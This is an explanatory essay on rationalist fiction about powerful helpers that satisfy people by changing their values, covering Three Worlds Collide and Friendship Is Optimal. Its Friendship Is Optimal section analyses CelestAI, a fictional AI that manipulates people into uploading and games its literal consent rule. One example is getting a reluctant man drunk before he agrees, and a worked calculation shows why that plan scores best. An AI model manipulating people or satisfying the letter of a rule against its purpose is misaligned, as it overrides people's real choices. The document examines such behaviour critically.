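# Rationalist fiction about optimizers that satisfy values by rewriting them

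## The stories, their readers and the ideas they assume

Rationalist fiction is a branch of speculative fiction that grew up around two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its characters reason explicitly, and its plots explore an idea. In a handful of these stories, a kind and enormously powerful being, alien or artificial, gives people satisfying lives partly by changing what they want and feel. The two main examples are *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman. Readers disagree sharply about whether the futures in these stories are good.

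### Two stories and where they appeared

According to *rat traps*, an essay on rationalist writing in the magazine Asterisk, the usual account of the genre's origin starts in the comments section of Overcoming Bias. That site is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog, but it began as a group blog about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for "applied rationality".

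In March 2009 Yudkowsky set a standard for this fiction. He complained that nobody can go home and do what Sherlock Holmes does, because Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic and the reader learns no method. Yudkowsky wanted characters to use techniques they had learned, in scenes that explain the techniques and let the reader experience using them. He could think of only two earlier writers who had fully done this, A. E. van Vogt and Marc Stiegler.

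Yudkowsky had already tried something similar in *Three Worlds Collide*. He posted its opening on 30 January 2009, just before LessWrong opened, and the story's index page lists eight parts, including a "Normal Ending" and a "True Ending". In the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human science ship reaches a recent nova and finds an alien ship already there. The crew must decide at once whether to raise their defences. The aliens have left theirs down, and Akon, who chairs the ship's command, takes this as a gesture of goodwill that humans should return. The pilot objects that the aliens lose nothing by it, because their ship is so much weaker that no shield would save it, and that leaving the shield down tempts the humans to do the same. In much of the story, people argue like this about what they have reason to believe while something terrible may be about to happen.

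The story is set in a future where AI never worked, so the powerful helpers are aliens. The crew first meets the Babyeaters, whose morality requires them to eat most of their children when the children are old enough to talk and protest. It then meets the Superhappies, who feel no pain, want no one else to feel it, and offer to rid humanity of it. In a preface, Yudkowsky says the story illustrates "naturalistic metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. A naturalistic version looks for the answer in the natural world, without appealing to a god or a separate moral realm. Yudkowsky also calls the story "widely popular and widely criticized" in the preface.

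Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* came out of the same community. Iceman circulated a draft on LessWrong, where readers helped edit it, and in November 2012 began posting it in instalments on FIMFiction, a site for fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. As TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, describes the premise, the toy company Hasbro commissions an official online game from a studio whose head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on AI. The studio builds CelestAI, an AI version of the cartoon character Princess Celestia. CelestAI has one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

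In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, the essayist Gwern reports that readers of the story divided about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Gwern gives as a typical reaction that the story's world would be hell and still an improvement on ours. This is one well-read fan's impression, not the result of a survey, but such a split is unusual, since most fictional dystopias are clearly recognizable as dystopias.

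Yudkowsky says he makes such arguments as stories because non-fiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. Readers of an essay can suppose that a benevolent power offers to change what they want, and feel very little. A story puts the offer to a particular person who has to answer by the end of the chapter. The drawback is that the author also controls the rest of the scenario, and some readers have objected to those other choices. The LessWrong post *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved* disputes that three species would come to understand one another so easily. (Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they turn out to be right.) A reply on the same page compares this to asking whether the trolley has brakes, in the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway trolley, and adds that the story's translation system is in effect a superintelligent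 AI. The comparison is fair, but the remark about translation fits the opening part poorly, since the humans' translator there is an old program from the ship's archive that reports 70% confidence and produces lines such as "YOU SPEAK LIKE BABY CRUNCH CRUNCH".

Still, an author may stipulate almost anything in a thought experiment, as long as the conclusion does not tacitly depend on it. The most important stipulation in these two stories is that the helper is competent. Ordinary arguments against utopia tend to predict that it would fail. A helper that can deliver what it promises removes that objection, leaving the question of whether success would be good for the people who receive it.

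### The vocabulary

Both stories lean on terms that their first readers already knew.

An *optimizer* is an agent or process that steers the world toward whatever scores highest on some measure. A chess program is one, since it searches for the moves most likely to win. An optimizer need not have malice or any other feelings.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might give 10 to arriving dry and on time, 6 to arriving dry but late, and 4 to arriving wet but on time. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard method is to multiply each number by its probability and add the results. If the bus always keeps her dry but runs late one day in five, it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If cycling always gets her there on time but leaves her wet half the time, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so she takes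 the bus. An optimizer with a utility function compares all its available actions this way. The numbers can be based on anything, including how satisfied other people are.

A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake. If a clerk works a dull job to pay for piano lessons, and plays the piano for no further reason, then playing is a terminal value and the wages are only a means. The difference matters when a want changes. If the clerk learns that the lessons are free, the desire for overtime will fade, which is ordinary learning. But removing the clerk's love of the piano changes what the clerk ultimately wants, even though no fact about pianos has changed.

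*Wireheading* means producing pleasure or a reward signal without the events that normally cause it, as researchers did in the 1950s by sending current into the reward centres of rats' brains. The word comes from a 1969 novella by the science fiction writer Larry Niven. Wireheading need not change what a person values. A man with a wire in his head may neglect his children while still believing that they matter more than the current.

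*Uploading* means scanning a brain and running the mind as software. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), rich people who are dying have their brains scanned and carry on as programs called Copies. Uploading matters to stories about changed minds because a mind that runs as software can be edited like any other program, without the drugs or surgery needed to change a living brain.

### Three ways to satisfy someone

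Suppose a house is at 14 degrees, its occupant prefers 20, and a helper measures its success by the gap between the two. The helper can heat the house to 20, alter the occupant to prefer 14, or leave both unchanged and create a new occupant who has always preferred 14. Each option results in someone living in the house with a gap of zero, so all three get a perfect score on a measure that records only the gap for whoever lives there.

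A powerful helper can change the world to suit a person, change the person to suit the world, or make new people who suit either. Changing what a person wants or feels is called *value rewriting*. Most people would readily call heating a cold room help. They would hesitate to say the same of altering the occupant to be perfectly comfortable in the cold, even if they could not say what he had lost.

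Making new people raises a different difficulty, because no existing person is changed and the new people can't be asked beforehand. Another of Egan's novels, *Incandescence*, is a clear example. As the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2019) describes it, an alien people survives by moving into space habitats and engineers its descendants to feel bliss while they work to keep the habitats running. The ancestors also remove most of the descendants' curiosity so that they will be happy in such a limited environment, but leave it in a few individuals of each generation in case of danger. In most generations those few are miserable outcasts, and in an emergency they save everyone. Some people therefore still suffer for the general contentment, even though the designers were free to choose the minds as well as the habitat. New people can also be made to suit an existing person. For example, a helper could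 design a companion who finds one lonely man's anecdotes fascinating.

A helper can combine methods, which is part of what makes both central stories difficult. A measure of satisfaction alone gives the helper no reason to prefer the heating. That preference has to come from a rule about what the helper may do or from a fuller account of what it is supposed to satisfy.

### Earlier versions of the idea

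Science fiction depicted value rewriting long before LessWrong existed. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town with a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They start by changing the world, working for free, taking over every job and forbidding anything that might injure anyone. This makes people wretched, and the humanoids treat those who resist by operating on their brains. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him, and afterwards he has no memory of his earlier life and says he is happy.

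Sledge shows why it matters when a person gives approval. *Prior endorsement* is approval of a change by the person as they are before it, and *later endorsement* is approval by the person it produces. Sledge gives later endorsement to a change he would never have approved beforehand. The surgeons produced his approval and his contentment in the same operation, which is a reason to distrust the approval. Williamson did not see the humanoids as simple villains. In a 1991 interview he traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where adults he loved, and therefore could not hate, shut him away from every hazard.

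Egan's characters do to themselves what the humanoids did to Sledge. In *Permutation City*, Peer is a Copy who "persistently rewrites who he is", as the reviewer at Reactor puts it. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* quotes the passage in which Peer is making table legs in a simulated workshop. He has finished 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he had a passion for higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory, the algebra of symmetry. His exoself, a program that edits his mind from outside, imposes each new vocation at random intervals. This is close to wireheading, but Peer's pleasure does come from the work, which he does with care. His desire to carve table legs, however, came from the exoself and not from anything about the legs.

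In *Attempting Immortality*, a scholarly reading of the novel, Farnell (2000) traces Peer's self-transformation to its end. Peer gives himself a series of invented pasts, which in effect destroy David Hawthorne, the man he began as. He becomes a succession of people linked by only a little memory, and finally gives up the idea that one real person endures through the changes. Farnell thinks Peer may by then have crossed the line between transforming himself and dying.

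Mark, the narrator of Egan's *Reasons to Be Cheerful* (1997), would like to avoid that fate. The story first appeared in the magazine *Interzone*, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Egan singles it out as particularly effective. When Mark is twelve, a brain tumour floods him with Leu-enkephalin, a chemical that signals happiness. This accidental wireheading keeps him happy even though he is likely to die. The cure then kills the neurons that respond to the chemical, and he spends eighteen years unable to enjoy anything.

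At thirty, Mark receives a prosthesis, a programmable foam that replaces the dead tissue. Its designer, Durrani, starts it off with a network drawn from the brains of about 4,000 dead men, including every version wherever their wiring differed. She expects what is left of Mark's own brain to pare this down to the tastes he would have had, but it doesn't, and after the third day the network hardly changes. He finds every face beautiful and rates every piece of music at least 18 out of 20.

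Durrani offers to switch the prosthesis off or let him choose what makes him happy. He chooses the second, using controls that appear as sliders in his field of vision. When he lowers his rating of a piece by Beethoven from about 19 to 10, it stays pleasant but no longer captivates him. Over the next months he adjusts his desires so that he craves nothing less healthy than fruit and wants a lean body. To fall in love, he turns his interest in people down to 3 or 4, then slowly raises it while a randomly chosen customer browses in the bookshop where he works. He asks her out for coffee.

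It is hard to imagine fuller permission than Mark's, since he understands the device, works it himself and can reverse any setting. But he has no basis for choosing. He can make himself happy with any choice, so his happiness is no evidence that he chose well, and he sees that all his choices might be wrong. He also cannot always tell whose preferences he is consulting. The network has left him equally attracted to men and women, and he would like to simplify his life by dropping one attraction, but the thought of losing either feels like a disfigurement. He wonders whether that reluctance is his own or the prosthesis protecting itself. Lacking anything better, he falls back on two rules from childhood, that he should not deceive himself and should not hurt anyone. He knows that both rules would allow him to turn up his satisfaction with being alone and never want anything more.

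## The offer to end all pain in "Three Worlds Collide"

In *Three Worlds Collide*, another species offers to end pain for every human being and could do so without asking, whereas Mark at least works the controls himself. Yudkowsky prepares for this offer by first putting the humans in the stronger position, facing other aliens whose way of life they cannot stand.

### What the humans make of the Babyeaters

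In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew works out how the Babyeaters' morality evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of offspring at a time and began farming when they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Tribes kept their young together in pens but could not feed them all. A tribe did better if it killed most of them early and fed the rest well, but each parent could gain by hiding a child or favouring its own. The tribes treated such parents as traitors. Honour and friendship later developed from the same emotions, and the Babyeater word for "good" literally means eating children.

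A contributor to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* objects that animals with such large broods would never grow attached to each child, so eating them would be no sacrifice. Yudkowsky told readers that it would be cheating to describe something evolution could not produce, but he admitted choosing baby-eating aliens first and working out the explanation afterwards. The moral argument only requires that such a species could exist.

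The children have full-sized brains. They play, and they run away when the adults come for them. Their brains are hard crystal, which digests slowly, and the ship's engineer thinks a swallowed child takes about a month to die. Every year the adults eat ten times as many children as there are adults. They could have used their technology to bear one child at a time, but they regard the killing as the central truth of life and chose to keep it.

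The pilot wants to come back with an army to rescue the children, but the Master of Fandom, the crew's expert on stories, asks what happens when they grow up and want to eat their own. The ship's psychologist thinks the Babyeaters would loathe themselves if humans altered them to bear only one child. Persuasion looks hopeless too. The Babyeaters try it themselves, sending a long, courteous message that urges humans to eat their own children because harsher selection would speed up human evolution. The novelist Peter Watts remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew has surprising difficulty saying why the practice is wrong. Still, they agree that they cannot simply leave the children to be eaten.

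Akon refuses to fire on the Babyeater ship because its crew saw the humans first and did not fire on them. He thinks of this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

### The same argument turned on humans

Then a third ship arrives. Its Superhappy crew have just learned about the Babyeaters and are too distressed to function, so three emergency officers have taken over. One of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, speaks for her species. She says the Superhappies got rid of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict as soon as they had the technology. Humans still have all three, and the Superhappies feel human suffering as their own. She asks the humans to get rid of them too.

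Akon protests that humans chose to live this way. The Lady 3rd answers that the choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children never made that choice. She adds that a child in pain does not reflect on what the pain means and only wants it to stop.

The crew had used much the same reasoning about the Babyeaters. It has three premises:

1. The children suffer and call for it to stop.
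2. The adults' approval does not settle the matter, because the children do not share the beliefs behind it.
3. Outsiders who can end such suffering may do so, even if that means changing what the adults want.

The same argument would permit humans to rewrite the Babyeaters for the sake of Babyeater children, and the Superhappies to rewrite humans for the sake of human children. The crew's best joint proposal is to alter the Babyeater children so that they never want to eat their own children, sterilise the adults, and imprison or kill most of those who resist. As soon as someone posts it, other crew members point out what the same treatment would mean for humanity.

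Humans could reply that the two kinds of suffering are far from equal, and limit the third premise to extreme suffering or to killing. Being digested alive for a month is far worse than a grazed knee or a broken heart. The Superhappies would answer that ordinary childhood pain is already extreme by their standards. The Babyeaters could draw a line of their own. One reader suggested that they also dislike suffering but think the duty to eat their young outweighs it, much as humans think self-determination outweighs some minor pain. Even if each species would draw the line in a different place, some lines may be better justified than others. There is a reason to draw it at killing, because human children outlive most of their pains and can later decide what they think of them, while ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children don't live long enough to do so.

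The argument also supports less than the Superhappies want, because at most it justifies sparing children pain. Another reader proposed that humans be born with pain switched off and be free to switch it on when they are old enough to want it. That would meet every concern the Lady 3rd raises about children. To take pain away from adults who want to keep it, she has to rely on her other claim, that human choices matter little to her. The humans make no such claim about the Babyeaters. They object to what the adults do to their children, and nobody on the ship proposes to stop adult Babyeaters from doing anything to themselves.

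Akon then argues that the Superhappies must also think pain is sometimes better than its absence, since they hurt when others hurt and would surely feel diminished if they didn't. The Lady 3rd denies it. She says her people have a simple faculty for feeling whatever others feel, and they never bothered to make an exception for pain. If they met a species they could not repair, they would edit out the pain and keep an urge to relieve it. This implies, though she doesn't say so, that the Superhappies could end their own distress without changing humans. Their case for changing humans therefore has to rest on human suffering alone.

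It is also unclear why the parallel should bind the humans. On one naturalistic view in metaethics, Akon's word "good" refers to the things humans care about, such as children's lives, freedom and love, while the Babyeater word refers to eating children. The two species could agree on every fact and still want opposite things. Humans could then stop the Babyeaters and resist the Superhappies without contradicting themselves, because both policies would protect what humans value. They would learn from the parallel only how they look to outsiders. In *Interlude with the Confessor*, the fourth part of the story, one of the humans laments that all three species have empathy and a sense of fairness, and that this only means "we can be horrible by each others' standards".

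The parallel gives humans a reason to yield only if one rule applies to all species, and reciprocity is the obvious candidate. One reader opposed a war on the Babyeaters on these grounds, asking how humans would want a stronger species to treat them. But a rule in favour of rewriting weaker species would expose humans to rewriting as well as save the Babyeater children, and a rule against it would protect humans but abandon the children. Akon's crew would like a rule that protects both humans and the children, and the extra condition about severity is the most promising way to get one.

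### The terms

When Akon asks what the Superhappies intend, the Lady 3rd proposes to "combine and compromise the utility functions" of all three species until each finds the result good enough. Each species would change and receive something in return.

| Species | What it would change in itself | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat children only before they become self-aware; give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two other species that also produce extra infants and eat most of them just before self-awareness |
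| Humans | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; produce extra infants and eat most of them before self-awareness | Superhappies who make art that humans like and have a sense of humour; help in sharing thoughts during sex |
| Superhappies | Want more complex pleasures, provided the total hardly falls; learn art and humour, though still without lying; produce and eat infants | An end to human and Babyeater pain; sex with humans, using mechanical aids |

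The Superhappies store thoughts and genes in the same medium, so they exchange thoughts when they mate. They believe a version of this would deepen human love. They have also considered the Babyeaters' feelings, so the unaware infants would still run, scream and make simple spoken objections.

Akon finds the offer horribly reasonable. The humans had not thought of compensating the Babyeaters for anything. He also believes the Superhappies would have proposed the same thing even if they had been the weaker side. He thinks the change would make people less than human, but only slightly, because they would keep art, stories and love. As one reader commented on *Interlude with the Confessor*, the Superhappies still explore the universe and learn, so they are not wireheads.

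Akon's people are not a fixed standard of humanity either, since the same part of the story reveals that their society has legalised nonconsensual sex. Yudkowsky explained to startled readers that he imagined people still having boundaries of consent but drawing them in different places. Even so, these humans have already given up a value that most readers care about deeply, and they do not seem to miss it.

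### The two endings

While the crew argues, the engineer discovers in the Babyeaters' scientific data that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can blow up a star, a fact human physicists have long hidden. Ships travel through wormholes called starlines, which vanish when their star is destroyed. Destroying the star where the three species met would keep the Superhappies from ever reaching humanity, but it would also keep them from reaching the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying. Akon will not allow that, so he tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept the deal. The Superhappies promptly destroy the Babyeater ship, whose crew has refused the deal, and leave to prepare for war.

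The pilot screams and lunges. The Ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and may stun anyone who loses it, raises his stunner behind someone. Yudkowsky stopped there and told his readers he had two endings. The second would become the "True Ending" only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first. He took the labels from visual novels, interactive fiction that often has several endings, so "True" does not have to mean "right".

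In the Normal Ending, the Confessor stuns the pilot. Humanity accepts the bargain and the transformation goes ahead, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*. The Superhappies also adopt part of the Babyeaters' morality, though the Babyeaters had turned them down. When a reader asked why, Yudkowsky replied that they were being nice, and that this was the whole premise. He had made the Superhappies as nice as aliens could be while remaining "utterly alien and irrevocably opposed to human values". He added that some readers found themselves agreeing with the Superhappies, and that he wondered how this would turn out in real life. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* lists a preference for this ending among the most common reactions to the story.

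In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon, who is sane but would keep his word. The ship returns to its home colony, Huygens, which lies between the meeting place and Earth. Blowing up the colony's star cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity but leaves their route to the Babyeaters open, so they can still rescue the Babyeater children. The crew gives the fifteen billion people in the Huygens system three hours and forty-one minutes to evacuate. The president says that this is too short to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, while eight hours would be enough for everyone. She demands nine and threatens to destroy the ship, and her own Confessor stuns her. At the end, the starline is gone, and ships that waited to load one more child are still queuing there.

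Yudkowsky presents this as a morally mixed victory. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" But in the final minutes, the Confessor explains that people can easily kill billions if they only have to press a button and believe they are protecting their tribe, whether or not they are right. The engineer is in agony over having just helped destroy his home planet. When someone suggests that he let the Confessor stun him, he refuses, because he thinks that would concede the Superhappies' point about pain.

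### Merging utility functions

What would it mean to combine two species' utility functions? The simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose humans score human life with pain at 10 and human life without it at 4. Superhappies score the first at −50 and the second at 0. Give the humans' scores a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and give the Superhappies' scores the remainder, 1 − *w*. The combined scores are then:

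- with pain: 10*w* − 50(1 − *w*) = 60*w* − 50
- without pain: 4*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 4*w*

Humans keep pain only if 60*w* − 50 is greater than 4*w*, which means *w* must exceed 50/56, or about 89%. With equal weights, life with pain scores −20 and life without it scores 2, so pain is removed. Humans lose 6 points when pain is removed and the Superhappies gain 50, so humans would need more than eight times the Superhappies' weight to keep it.

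This result depends on the units of each utility function, which are arbitrary. Dividing all the Superhappies' scores by ten, to −5 and 0, leaves their preferences and choices unchanged, but it lowers the humans' threshold from 89% to about 45%. At equal weights, life with pain now scores 2.5 against 2 without it, so humans keep their pain.

A merger therefore needs some way to put two species on a common scale, which their choices alone cannot provide. One option is to rescale each species' values so that the worst outcome under discussion gets 0 and the best gets 1. In this example, both sides then have one point at stake and whoever has the larger weight wins, so the argument shifts to how to set the weights. The Superhappies might say that they can compare feelings directly because they share them, but they have misread humans before. They first took human childbirth for a pleasure, as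 it is for them, and put the mistake into the pornographic greeting they sent the humans.

Compromising on an outcome is different from merging values. Two parties can use a weighted sum to choose an outcome and still want different things. Under this kind of compromise, humans would live without pain and wish they had it back. The Superhappies propose to change that wish too, so that humans would afterwards score their new life at, say, 10. A merger has to be judged by the scores people give it before their values change, because if the later scores counted in its favour, almost any deal would pass, including one in which humans rewrote the Superhappies to love heartbreak.

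By those scores, humans fall from 10 to 4, and the compensation has to make up the difference. If the Superhappies' new art and jokes and the gift of shared thought are worth 3 points to humans, humans end up at 7. That is better than being changed without compensation but worse than being left alone, so whether humans have gained depends on what would have happened without a deal.

### Whether the deal is fair

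Akon does not have the option of being left alone. When the pilot refuses the offer, the psychologist tells him softly that she doesn't think the Superhappies were offering that option. The crew estimates that the Superhappies are two hundred years ahead in technology and think fifteen to thirty times as fast. The Lady 3rd admits that she ought to hear the humans' ideas before giving her own, but she gives hers first. She asks for a quick answer because children are dying, and she treats one man's inclination as good evidence of what other human leaders would decide. That still leaves the problem of what it would take for individuals to agree.

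A powerful party can still propose fair terms. Akon sensibly asks whether it would make the same offer if it were weak, and the Superhappies probably would. But they also decide what counts as compensation. Several readers protested that humans hardly care whether Superhappies tell jokes. One suggested a smaller exchange, in which humans would give up bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression while the Superhappies stayed as they were. Under the actual terms, all three species give up all pain, and the Superhappies make concessions on matters they care much less about.

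The Babyeaters' refusal is harder to explain. They seem to gain from the deal, since two more species would start eating infants. But they honour the practice because parents love their children and sacrifice them anyway. Eating creatures that have no awareness and are built to scream may well strike them as a mockery of that sacrifice. One reader concluded that the compromise was not symmetrical, because fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed it had they been the stronger side. Another thought the Superhappies should have kept offering more until they found terms the Babyeaters would accept, even terms the Superhappies could not accept themselves, and then bargained from there. The Superhappies instead fired on the Babyeaters' ship, which had attacked nobody.

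The Superhappies can reply that children die every day the negotiation continues, and that giving the adult Babyeaters a veto would let the killing go on for as long as they held out. That is a strong defence of intervening, but it doesn't show that the Babyeaters were given a bargain. It is also much weaker in the human case, where no one is eating the children and a few years of talks would have been acceptable.

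Even fair mergers cause a problem when repeated. A reader asked what would happen to the Superhappies if they met one species after another, each pulling their values in the same direction. If every merger gives equal weight to the existing group and the newcomer, a founding member's original values make up half the mixture after one merger, a quarter after two, and less than a thousandth after ten. Values that every species shares, perhaps curiosity or companionship, would survive, but the distinctive ones would fade until no species would recognise the result as anything it had originally wanted.

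The same rule is easy to exploit. Another reader proposed that humanity split itself into isolated pockets by blowing up Earth's sun, so that the Superhappies would have to compromise with each pocket separately. With equal weights, the mixture would be half human after the first pocket, three-quarters after the second and seven-eighths after the third. Counting individuals instead would prevent this, but whoever bred fastest would gain the most weight. The Superhappy ship can divide in two every thirty-five hours near the nova, and the crew suspects that its passengers multiply quickly too.

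### Dividing space and leaving minds alone

People with incompatible tastes usually divide the house or the budget and do as they like with their own share, rather than merging their tastes. One exasperated reader asked why the three species could not do this, leaving the Babyeaters to their customs and asking for the same in return.

Such a division needs no common scale for utilities, because nobody has to add them up. It doesn't dilute anyone's values, however many species join. It is also easier to undo than a merger, because people who still remember what they wanted can renegotiate a treaty about territory, while a merged species may no longer see anything to renegotiate.

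A border works well only when each party cares mainly about what happens on its own side. In the worked example, the Superhappies assign −50 to human pain wherever it occurs, so a border does not change that score. The humans feel the same way about the Babyeater children. One reader remarked that the Superhappies did not know about human children until that day and could avoid the distress by not looking. That would spare the Superhappies distress, but someone who cares about a suffering child wants the child to be well, and not knowing about the child does not help the child.

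A better deal could still include a border. Humans might keep their own space and their adult lives as they are, in exchange for sparing their children pain. No one on the ship suggests this to the Lady 3rd, though it would remove the strongest part of her complaint and humans would give up much less.

In the True Ending, humans separate themselves from the Superhappies by force, killing people at Huygens in the process. Humans keep their pain, and the Superhappies go on to the Babyeaters. Some readers thought the crew should first have threatened to blow up the star at the meeting place. Destroying it would have cut off the Superhappies' only route to the Babyeaters, whom they were most anxious to reach, so they might have agreed to leave humanity alone. But the Superhappies would have had to believe that the humans were willing to abandon the Babyeater children for good, and Akon's crew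 had just found that they were not.

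## An AI that needs permission in "Friendship Is Optimal"

Unlike the Superhappies, CelestAI in Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* needs each person's consent. Its maker, Hanna, programmed it never to upload people or edit their minds without their agreement, and it never breaks the rule as she wrote it. Almost the entire human race still ends up living as ponies inside its computers.

### The goal, word by word

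According to TV Tropes' plot summary, Hanna's earlier AI, Loki, which she made for a game called *The Fall of Asgard*, showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down. She fears that a badly programmed AI will destroy humanity, and she creates CelestAI to try to prevent that. Hasbro just wants an online game that is not mainly about fighting.

In a launch announcement that LessWrong displays with the post *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), Iceman describes CelestAI as an optimizer written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies", and almost every word of that goal matters to the plot.

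For CelestAI, to "satisfy" someone is to push their satisfaction towards the highest level theoretically possible, whereas in ordinary speech a satisfied customer needs nothing more. It can measure its progress because it has complete knowledge of an uploaded mind. Residents see some of these measurements in the "bits" the game awards them. One resident compares two awards and wonders whether an idea he has just had will really make him four times happier than a particularly good bout of sex. A goal like this has no natural stopping point. Someone told to make a house as warm as possible, rather than to keep it at 20 degrees, would eventually burn the furniture for more heat.

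A definition in CelestAI's program determines who counts as human. Uploaded people still meet it after they have hooves, so it does not require a human body. It need not match the word's ordinary meaning.

CelestAI gives its residents what they want, which may not be pleasure and may not be good, so it is not simply wireheading them. It cannot judge anyone morally. Some residents go on fighting and killing in the game because they enjoy it. Residents never feel more than fairly minor physical pain, but they can still suffer mentally. CelestAI lets some of them die if they ask to and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

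The phrase "through friendship and ponies" comes from the toy company's brand, and it limits which satisfactions count. Suppose a fisherman would rate his life on Earth at 90 out of 100, with 5 of those points coming from the game, and his life as a pony at 70. He would be better off staying on Earth. But on the strictest reading of the goal, CelestAI compares 70 with 5, because the other 85 points come from fishing and don't count. In a running joke, CelestAI keeps amending its own statements to add the phrase.

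The clause also creates a reason to edit minds, since people who grew up with hands and human lovers will not automatically enjoy life as ponies. Sometimes CelestAI adapts the world to them instead. Its ponies are vegetarian, but it grows plants that taste of meat for residents who would miss it. Pregnancy is painless and takes three months. Several of its departures from the cartoon exist partly to reduce the number of edits it has to make to people's minds.

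### What Hanna ruled out

Hanna limits how CelestAI may pursue the goal. It may not upload people without their consent or coerce them into giving it. It may edit a person's mind only if that person wants the edit at a fundamental level and says so aloud or in writing. On some occasions it must also tell the truth.

An optimizer treats a limit differently from a goal. It discards the forbidden actions and then picks the highest-scoring action that remains. CelestAI chooses the action *a* that maximises expected satisfaction *S*(*a*) among actions for which *C*(*a*) = 1, where *C* is the programmed test for consent. CelestAI gains nothing by passing the test comfortably or by caring about what the test was supposed to protect.

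Suppose that uploading a reluctant man is worth 100 points and leaving him on Earth is worth 5. If CelestAI asks him plainly, there is a 10% chance that he will agree. If it gives him a drink first, the chance is 50%. If it waits until his friends have left and then gives him a drink, the chance is 90%. The expected scores are:

- asking plainly: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5
- asking after a drink: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5
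- waiting, then asking after a drink: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5

CelestAI uploads him only if he agrees, so all three plans respect the limit. The third one wins easily.

According to TV Tropes, the consent CelestAI needs for an upload does not have to be informed. CelestAI can accept the right words even from someone who has little idea what they are agreeing to or is in no state to decide. When one character protests that arranging events until a person gives in amounts to coercion, CelestAI replies that it is not coercion by the definition in its program. The program does not check whether such an agreement has any moral force.

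Hanna also put no limit on what CelestAI might do with matter that no human is using, or with living things outside its definition of a human. According to TV Tropes, there are hints that she mostly knew what would follow and chose it as the best outcome available before somebody built something worse. If so, the story is more about someone who accepted a flawed wish because she was running out of time than about a careless programmer.

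### The game and Light Sparks

*Equestria Online* starts as entertainment, and CelestAI, which runs it, knows a great deal about human psychology. Players can't buy anything with badges, bits or high scores, which are there for bragging rights. But people like to see numbers go up, so CelestAI can use these rewards to steer what players do.

It would presumably also talk to each player differently. Another fan writer, Chatoyance, set a story in the same world. In a comment on that story, someone who appears to be Iceman concedes that the original can fairly be criticized on this point, because its CelestAI sounds much the same to everyone. In Chatoyance's version, CelestAI immediately pronounces a new player's unusual name correctly and tells her to go to bed. One reader called the correct pronunciation unnerving, and another was frightened without knowing why.

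David, the player who becomes Light Sparks, is a lonely young man who has had no luck with dating. In the game he stands up for a pony called Butterscotch when others bully her, and a romance follows. CelestAI exploits the contrast with his life at college, telling him that most of the attractive women there chase a minority of "bad boys" and that people have lied to him all his life about girls wanting someone nice. The story never establishes whether this is true, but the argument persuades David, and he agrees to upload.

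David agrees to move permanently into the game and give up his human body. According to TV Tropes, uploading also changes the mind, so that an uploaded person can move a pony's body as if after years of practice, knows the right social gestures and finds ponies physically attractive. David still has to learn magic from nothing, starting with how to use his horn, almost certainly because he values learning things that way. CelestAI therefore gives him only the skills he would find tedious to learn.

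The attraction to ponies is the only one of these changes that affects what a person wants. David was in love with Butterscotch before he uploaded, so an edit that lets him desire her helps him have something he already wanted.

Most of the other changes are to the world around David. CelestAI gives Butterscotch a neural network of her own, which turns her from a game character into a real mind. It lets her keep most of her history but deletes the constant bullying, which had served its purpose of bringing the two of them together. David lives in a *shard*, a version of Equestria designed around one resident or a few, and his has about twenty mares to every stallion. Judged only by what he wanted beforehand, David has done well, though that leaves aside what anyone owes to a companion made or remade for somebody else.

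### Lars

Lars wants nothing to do with ponies, which he finds girlish. He dislikes the deal CelestAI negotiated with Hasbro to allow uploading, but he supports it because it will make him rich and he can claim the idea as his own. Then so many people upload that his money starts to lose its value, and he complains that he can't spend it on making himself happy. At an upload centre, a restaurant owner furious at what is happening smashes a statue with a frying pan and threatens Lars with the pan.

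CelestAI forces Lars to come to a centre to talk, and enrages him by calling him Hoppy Times, his pony name. It serves him a single virtual beer, which makes him drunk, and the story suggests that CelestAI has injected a large amount of alcohol into his bloodstream. He agrees to upload while drunk.

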